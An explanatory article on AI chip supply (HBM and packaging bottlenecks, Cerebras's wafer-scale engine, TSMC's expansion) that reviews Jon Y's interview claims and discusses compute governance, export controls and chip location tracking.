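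The expansion eased the shortage. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used almost all of TSMC's CoWoS output in late 2024 and early 2025. They now use 80–85% of it, which leaves some for other customers. The same four companies used only about 11% of the world's most advanced logic wafers in 2024 and 2025, so they could get more by outbidding phone and PC makers. CoWoS and HBM go almost entirely into AI chips, so to get more of those, they had to wait for new factories.

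HBM then replaced packaging as the tightest limit on AI chip supply. The newest accelerators carry much more of it, with 288 GB in Nvidia's B300 compared with 141 GB in the H200. HBM's share of an AI chip's component costs rose from about half at the start of 2024 to about two-thirds by the end of 2025. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including the lithography machines.

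In May 2026, Epoch AI expected the HBM bottleneck to last through 2027. SK Hynix said in October that the wider memory shortage could last through 2030. Ganglani reports that the company has long-term agreements for more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity, but Schoon (2026), in *RAMageddon is ready to rage on through 2030*, describes SK Hynix as sold out through 2029. Micron had allocated all of its 2026 HBM by the end of 2025, according to S&P Global (2026), and began shipping HBM4 for Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems in March.

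Memory makers benefit when buyers expect a long shortage, because buyers are then more likely to sign contracts early. Investors seem less certain that demand will last. By late October, SK Hynix's shares had fallen by just over half from their peak earlier in the year, as worries grew that AI spending would slow. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) also warns of overcapacity. New factories take years to build, so they could open after demand has weakened.

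### Cerebras's uncut wafer

The Californian company Cerebras was already selling something close to a chip with half a wafer's worth of memory in 2023, when Jon Y doubted that anyone could make one economically. Its Wafer-Scale Engine (WSE) is a square of silicon about 21.5 centimeters on each side, and SRAM takes up about half of its area. It uses neither HBM nor CoWoS.

The printing limit still applies, so TSMC prints 84 identical rectangles on each wafer. Normally, a saw would cut along the strips between them, but Cerebras runs wires across the strips to join the rectangles into one chip. SIGOPS's *Wafer-Scale AI Compute* describes the result as a mesh of hundreds of thousands of cores, each with its own memory, arithmetic circuits and router.

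Some defects are inevitable on an area this large. Cerebras keeps the cores very small so that a defect disables little of the chip. The current WSE-3 has 970,000 cores but needs only 900,000. For each batch of wafers, Cerebras pays for a custom set of masks for the upper wiring layers, which route signals around the bad cores. Xie and colleagues report that nearly every wafer ends up usable, although the extra masks add considerably to the cost.

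The advantage is memory bandwidth. The table compares two versions of the WSE-3 with Nvidia's B300. Cerebras announced the faster version, the WSE-3 Turbo, in August 2026.

| Measure | Nvidia B300 | WSE-3 | WSE-3 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main memory | 288 GB of HBM | 44 GB of SRAM | 44 GB of SRAM |
| Memory bandwidth | 8 TB/s | 21,600 TB/s | 43,200 TB/s |
| Link to other chips | 900 GB/s | 150 GB/s | 300 GB/s |

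The 70-billion-weight model from the H100 example would need two WSE-3 wafers, which could read all the weights in about 3 microseconds, compared with 21 milliseconds on the H100. If memory were the only limit, one user could receive about 300,000 tokens a second. Real speeds are far lower because arithmetic and passing signals between cores and wafers also take time. Cerebras (2026) reports more than 4,400 tokens a second per user on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, up to 30 times as fast as GPUs, but doesn't name the GPU system it used for comparison. The model is also small next to the leading ones.

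Cerebras advertises 125 quadrillion operations a second for the WSE-3, but this assumes the chip can skip seven of every eight calculations because they involve a zero. Without that assumption, the figure is 15.6 quadrillion.

### What the wafer costs

Large models need many wafers. Xie and colleagues consider DeepSeek V4, an open model with 1.6 trillion weights, and estimate that the price of 24 Cerebras CS-3 systems would buy five racks of Nvidia's GB300. The 24 wafers have about 1 TB of memory in total, while the five racks have about 100 TB of HBM. Nvidia's racks can therefore serve many more users at once and keep much longer conversations in memory. In May 2026 Cerebras's public service accepted at most 128,000 tokens per request, but almost half of the requests that SemiAnalysis collected from AI coding tools were longer.

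The slow link between wafers makes this harder to solve. Loading 70 GB of weights through the WSE-3's link would take almost half a second, so the weights have to stay on the wafer. Cerebras gives each wafer a few layers of the model and sends only the intermediate results to the next one. It can't add faster links only at the edge, because all 84 rectangles must be identical. Every rectangle would need the extra circuits, which would waste space in the middle ones.

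Cooling is expensive too. One WSE-3 uses about 25 kilowatts, and ServeTheHome estimates that the Turbo uses about 54. The CS-3 needs water at about 21°C, while Nvidia's comparable racks accept water as warm as 45°C, which outside air can often cool without refrigeration. Cerebras's Oklahoma data center uses a large chiller plant.

The bare wafer costs about $20,000, but Xie and colleagues estimate that the parts for a CS-3 rack cost $450,000, including a separate memory server. Much of the difference comes from custom power, cooling and packaging. Customers have paid far more than the parts cost. The first Cerebras system sold for roughly $2–3 million, and the second for "several" million, according to *Cerebras Unveils Wafer Scale Engine Two (WSE2)*.

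Customers are nevertheless paying for speed. OpenAI agreed to buy 750 megawatts of computing capacity from Cerebras, in a deal that Cerebras (2026) values at more than $20 billion. Cerebras raised $6.4 billion when it went public in the second quarter of 2026. *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that its core revenue in the third quarter was $230.9 million, up 70% from a year earlier, and that it had $26 billion in outstanding orders. Cerebras also announced Microsoft as a customer. But it still loses money, and much of its future revenue depends on OpenAI.

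Cerebras's newest system, the CS-4, holds three Turbo wafers, and the company said in August that the first would ship that quarter. The Turbo is twice as fast as the WSE-3, mainly because it runs at double the clock rate, but it has no additional memory. SRAM cells have almost stopped shrinking, so adding more memory would mean giving up cores. Cerebras plans new silicon for the CS-5 in 2027. It plans to stack DRAM on top of the wafer in the CS-6, which has no date yet, according to Gear Live's *Cerebras Built a Chip the Size of a Dinner Plate* (2026).

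## What the explainers add to debate on compute supply, scaling and governance

Interviewers often ask Jon Y for forecasts, which his history videos rarely need. Two of his interviews cover AI hardware at length. The podcast Hear This Idea recorded one in early August 2023. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel hosted the other in October 2024, with a second guest, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, who often disagreed with Jon Y.

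### Money before physics

In 2023, Silicon Valley could not buy enough GPUs. Jon Y told the Hear This Idea podcast that the shortage was mostly a planning problem. Demand had risen unexpectedly, as it had when carmakers ran short of chips a couple of years earlier, and factories take time to increase production. "The only thing the semiconductor industry wants is money," he said. He expected TSMC, Samsung and Intel to keep improving chips for another 10 to 20 years if the money kept coming.

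He reasoned that each new manufacturing process costs more to develop than the last, so a large customer has to pay for it. Intel once did this with its own processors, and by 2023 Apple was doing it for TSMC. He said the industry's great fear was that Apple would one day decide its chips were good enough. In 2024 he told Dwarkesh Patel that the coming 2-nanometer process was economically "a monstrosity", possible only because about five companies spent so heavily. Dylan Patel thought it might not have been viable without demand from AI.

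In 2023, Jon Y called memory the main bottleneck for AI. When asked a year later where he would start a hardware company, he chose memory.

He had little interest in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, and called it a moving goalpost. He said in 2023 that TSMC's people worried about shipping the next process and having enough capacity, and left AGI to "big brain people" at conferences. He did expect AI to help design chips, but when the host suggested that this might make chips 1% or 5% cheaper to produce, he compared that gain to meeting an annual target at work.

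His account therefore covers how supply responds to money, but not whether building ever larger models is worth the money. He raised that question in 2024, arguing that AI would need to become a business the size of smartphones and that the chip industry would need convincing by 2026 or 2027. He also said the whole plan depended on GPT-5, then OpenAI's next major model, being good. He recalled that investment in optical technology collapsed in the early 2000s and hadn't recovered two decades later, and said the same could happen to AI.

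Dylan Patel replied that revenue could trail spending by a year or two, as long as investors saw enough in each new model to fund the next. Events so far support him, since spending on chips kept rising after GPT-5 came out to a mixed reception in August 2025. It is still unclear whether the spending will pay off, which was Jon Y's deeper concern.

### Did the shortage pass?

Jon Y predicted that people would stop talking about a GPU shortage once manufacturers had time to respond. He was right about where TSMC had room to grow. In the *Q2 2023 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2023), held about two weeks before his interview, chief executive C.C. Wei said the company could make enough AI processor dies but was short of CoWoS packaging capacity. He expected that shortage to ease toward the end of 2024.

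Renting an H100 cost $3 or $4 an hour in 2023, according to Dylan Patel, but by October 2024 a six-month contract cost $2.15 an hour or less. In 2026, however, the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* presented logic chips, memory and power as the main limits, and described an H100 as worth more than it had been three years earlier. Chips normally lose value quickly as better ones appear, so this points to a severe shortage.

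TSMC has expanded in response to the money on offer. In 2023 it planned to spend close to $32 billion on factories and equipment, and its plan for 2026 is $60–64 billion. It intends to build 13 factories for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan over the next few years and five or six abroad, according to *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026). But Wei said in October that the gap between supply and demand was still large, and that he couldn't tell whether it would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their orders.

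The delay comes from building the factories. Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, reports that TSMC has added another 3-nanometer factory to its plans for the Taiwanese city of Tainan, with production due in the first half of 2028. Jon Y was right that TSMC can expand if customers pay, but in 2023 he assumed supply could catch up with demand, which has kept growing while the factories are being built.

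### The 7% figure

To show how much room TSMC had, Jon Y said that high-performance computing (HPC) made up about 7% of its revenue, against about 20% for Apple. TSMC's figure for HPC was 44%. He probably confused HPC with AI server processors, which TSMC said brought in about 6%. HPC is a much broader category that includes many chips unrelated to AI.

With the right label, his argument holds. AI was a small part of TSMC's business and could grow a great deal. The host took this to mean that TSMC could make far more AI chips by shifting capacity away from phones. The company's later results show something different:

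| | Second quarter of 2023 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $15.7 billion | $46.7 billion |
| HPC share | 44% | 68% |
| Smartphone share | 33% | 21% |
| HPC revenue (calculated) | $6.9 billion | $31.8 billion |
| Smartphone revenue (calculated) | $5.2 billion | $9.8 billion |

TSMC's revenue from high-performance computing more than quadrupled while its smartphone revenue nearly doubled, so the company grew without abandoning phones, much as Jon Y had expected. Revenue overstates the growth in output because newer chips cost more.

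Jon Y accurately described TSMC as skeptical about AI. In 2023 the company expected AI server processors to reach a low-teens percentage of its revenue within five years, a forecast that was too cautious. Its chairman at the time, Mark Liu, said the company couldn't predict whether the sudden demand would continue into the next year.

### Energy to make and run a chip

Jon Y also said that about 70% of a microchip's energy goes into making it and only 30% into running it. For AI accelerators this is far off. Dylan Patel put the total draw of an H100, including its share of the server and cooling, at 1,200 to 1,400 watts. At the lower figure, over four years of constant use:

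- Running the chip: 1.2 kilowatts × 35,040 hours = about 42,000 kilowatt-hours
- Making it, if the 70/30 split were right: 42,000 × 70 ÷ 30 = about 98,000 kilowatt-hours

Patel estimated that Nvidia made close to 6 million chips of this generation in 2023 and 2024. At 98,000 kilowatt-hours each, making them would have taken about 590 terawatt-hours of electricity, roughly what Taiwan uses in two years. Yet by Jon Y's own estimate, TSMC uses 7–8% of Taiwan's energy to make all its chips. Memory makers elsewhere do some of the manufacturing, but that can't explain such a large gap.

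A split like his is plausible for a phone, which sits idle most of the day and draws little power. He concluded that finding enough power for chip factories was the bigger worry, but data centers that run accelerators need far more power.

### Who goes first on a new process

When asked on the Hear This Idea podcast what would change his expectations about the speed of AI progress, Jon Y said he would take notice if an AI company became the exclusive first customer for a new TSMC process. Apple and Huawei shared that position until US restrictions on Huawei left it to Apple alone.

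Nvidia has not done this. Its 2026 generation, Rubin, uses a 3-nanometer process, about three years after Apple's first 3-nanometer iPhone chip. TSMC began mass production of 2-nanometer chips in late 2025, and Wei attributes the demand to both phones and AI. Those chips made up 3% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to TSMC (2026), and 8% in the third. TSMC has so far been able to afford the "monstrosity". Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) reports that 2-nanometer shipments lowered the company's gross margin, but its profit still set a record.

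Waiting for Nvidia to go first was a poor test of AI's importance, because AI chips are usually too big for a brand-new process. New processes leave more defects on the wafer, and a large die is more likely to contain one. With 0.2 randomly scattered defects per square centimeter, the share of dies without any defect is:

- Phone chip of 1 square centimeter: e^(−0.2 × 1) = 82%
- H100-sized die of 8.14 square centimeters: e^(−0.2 × 8.14) = 20%

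Designers can switch off faulty cores and sell many of the damaged dies, but small chips still have a clear advantage early on. High-performance computing became by far the largest part of TSMC's business even though no AI company ever met Jon Y's condition.

### The case for governing AI through chips

Compute governance is policy that acts on AI through the chips and data centers it needs. Its supporters point out that a chip is a physical object that can be in only one place, while anyone who obtains a model's weights or a training method can copy it at almost no cost. Governments can count chips, tax them, refuse to export them or require their owners to report them.

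Counting chips also gives a rough limit on what their owner can train. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips that can each do a quadrillion (10^15) operations a second, and it keeps them 40% busy for 90 days:

- 10^5 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds = about 3 × 10^26 operations

An inspector could calculate this without seeing the company's code. At Dylan Patel's estimate of 1,200 to 1,400 watts per chip, the same cluster would draw 120 to 140 megawatts, which is hard to hide from a power company.

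The case is stronger because so few companies provide extreme ultraviolet machines, HBM and CoWoS packaging. Jon Y adds less familiar examples. He told Hear This Idea that Japanese companies make many of the blanks for lithography masks, and that only two or three companies, in Austria and Japan, make the machines that write patterns onto the masks. Customers also depend on suppliers after a sale, as SK Hynix found when Hanmi withdrew its service engineers.

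He also explains why newcomers rarely displace the leading suppliers. Japan's Rapidus aims to make 2-nanometer chips in 2027, but he expected its rivals to be at least a year or two ahead by then. Few customers will spend hundreds of millions of dollars designing a chip for a process that is already old. Meanwhile, TSMC keeps learning from work its customers pay for. A country cut off from the leading suppliers therefore needs money for a factory and either buyers who will accept worse chips for years or a government willing to cover the losses.

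### Ways around a choke point

China has such a government, and Jon Y doubts that controls can stop it. In 2024 he told Dwarkesh Patel that other technologies develop to compensate when a country loses access to lithography machines. For example, manufacturers can print fine patterns in several passes with older deep ultraviolet machines, which Canon and Nikon make as well as ASML. The extra passes raise costs and the risk of errors, but China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, has made 7-nanometer chips without extreme ultraviolet machines.

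HBM and CoWoS also have substitutes. Cerebras's wafer-scale chip needs neither, so a rule targeting only those two would not cover it, although the chip still depends on TSMC. Dylan Patel also considered packaging a weak target, because much of the wider industry is in places the United States would struggle to sanction.

Stockpiling is another problem, because machines that arrive before a ban can produce chips for years afterward. By Patel's figures, China accounted for about 48% of ASML's recent revenue and 45% of Applied Materials' in 2024, despite the restrictions. He thought SMIC could process 25,000 to 35,000 wafers of 7-nanometer chips a month, with 50 to 80 working chips on each. Even the low end would give 15 million AI chips a year if SMIC made nothing else. But SMIC used most of the wafers for other products, particularly phones, and Patel counted only about 600,000 of Huawei's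 Ascend 910B accelerators. Huawei's small share of the world's AI chips in 2025 suggests that turning working capacity into accelerators is much harder than this calculation implies.

Knowledge also moves with engineers, and it is much harder to control than machines, which export licenses can cover. Jon Y describes how Liang Mong Song, a senior TSMC researcher, left after losing a contest for promotion. He took colleagues to Samsung, which then won back a large part of Apple's business. TSMC sued him, and he moved to SMIC, which also advanced quickly.

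Even data centers may be easier to hide than advocates of compute governance assume. Patel argued that a gigawatt is a tiny part of China's power use, and that one aluminum plant there draws more than five gigawatts. He doubted that outsiders would notice if such a plant switched from making aluminum to training AI.

Jon Y first questioned the term "choke point" when discussing Chinese minerals. He accepted it for rare earths in the broadest sense, but pointed out that other countries used to process them and might do so again, and that rare earths had become cheap partly because someone subsidized them. He added that one could argue the same about chips. The comparison is limited, because many countries have refined minerals, while only ASML has ever sold an extreme ultraviolet machine.

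Jon Y asked what the export controls were trying to achieve, which is the right question. A few minutes later, when Dwarkesh Patel suggested that SMIC's low yields showed the controls working, Jon Y answered that "success means they stop", and China was not stopping. That is a very demanding standard. If the aim is to keep Chinese AI a few years behind, worse yields, higher costs and fewer chips all count as success. If the aim is to prevent China from ever building an advanced chip industry, the controls may even work against it, since Dylan Patel thought they had convinced Beijing of the industry's importance.

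### Export controls and chip tracking

The United States has restricted sales of advanced accelerators and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022, and added HBM in December 2024. In April 2025 it blocked the H20, a GPU that Nvidia had weakened to meet earlier limits, then allowed it again that summer. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider licenses for the much more powerful H200 case by case, but kept Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs under stricter rules.

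Dylan Patel had argued for part of this approach in 2024. He thought Washington should let China buy chips somewhat better than its own factories could make, while restricting the equipment those factories need. Otherwise, he argued, the controls would push customers toward Huawei and leave Huawei the tools to serve them. The objection is that every GPU sold helps Chinese AI developers immediately, while Beijing is likely to support its own chipmakers whatever Nvidia sells.

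Smuggling weakens any limit on finished chips. In 2024, Patel described GPUs reaching China through Singapore, Malaysia and other Asian countries, but thought the number was small compared with legal sales of more than a million a year. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, proposed catching such diversions by requiring advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location. In December 2025, Nvidia said it had built location software that customers could choose to install.

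One method limits where a chip could be by timing its reply to a server in a known place. The server sends a challenge that only that chip can answer. Signals travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond through optical fiber, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away. A smuggler can delay the reply but cannot make the signal travel faster than light.

A chip's location doesn't show who is using it. Patel expected Malaysia to have more than a gigawatt of data center capacity in 2025, mostly for ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. A chip there could pass every location check while training a Chinese model.

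### The channel's influence

People who discuss AI policy invite Jon Y and use his work. Lawfare, which publishes on law and national security, carries the podcast *ChinaTalk*, where he has been a guest several times. In one episode, he and Schneider discussed the main chip stories of 2024, including Huawei, SMIC and the energy needs of data centers. Another episode covered spending by the largest cloud companies (Schneider, 2025).

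Hear This Idea, a podcast with many early-career researchers among its listeners, links to Asianometry's playlists as further reading. Investors watch him too. On *Never Sell*, an investment newsletter's podcast, MBI describes spending "countless hours" on Asianometry's semiconductor playlists over three or four years. This is good evidence that he reaches people who write and talk about AI hardware, but it doesn't show that a video changed a law or an export rule.

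A serious objection to relying on him is that he is a generalist who works largely from other people's research, in a field where figures go out of date within months. Some of his numbers were also wrong when he gave them. In 2024, for example, he said that a process with 1,000 steps, each 98–99% successful, would have a 40% yield. At 99% per step, only about one chip in 23,000 would survive. A 40% yield requires each step to succeed about 99.9% of the time. His general point, that tiny failure rates add up, was still correct.

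Jon Y admits this weakness, and told Dwarkesh Patel that he feels like a fraud beside Dylan Patel. But expertise in the industry has become so narrow that specialists share the problem. He described how an expert in etching once praised his knowledge of lithography, while lithography experts praised his work on packaging. They were all judging subjects outside their own, so their praise is weak evidence of his accuracy.

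The narrowness of specialist knowledge is the best argument for Jon Y's work. Many technical papers are behind paywalls, and an engineer may know one machine thoroughly without knowing what happens two steps later in production. A policy analyst deciding whether to restrict HBM or lithography has to understand how the parts fit together. Jon Y's explanations make that possible without years of training, and the analyst can check a revenue figure against TSMC's quarterly results in a few minutes.
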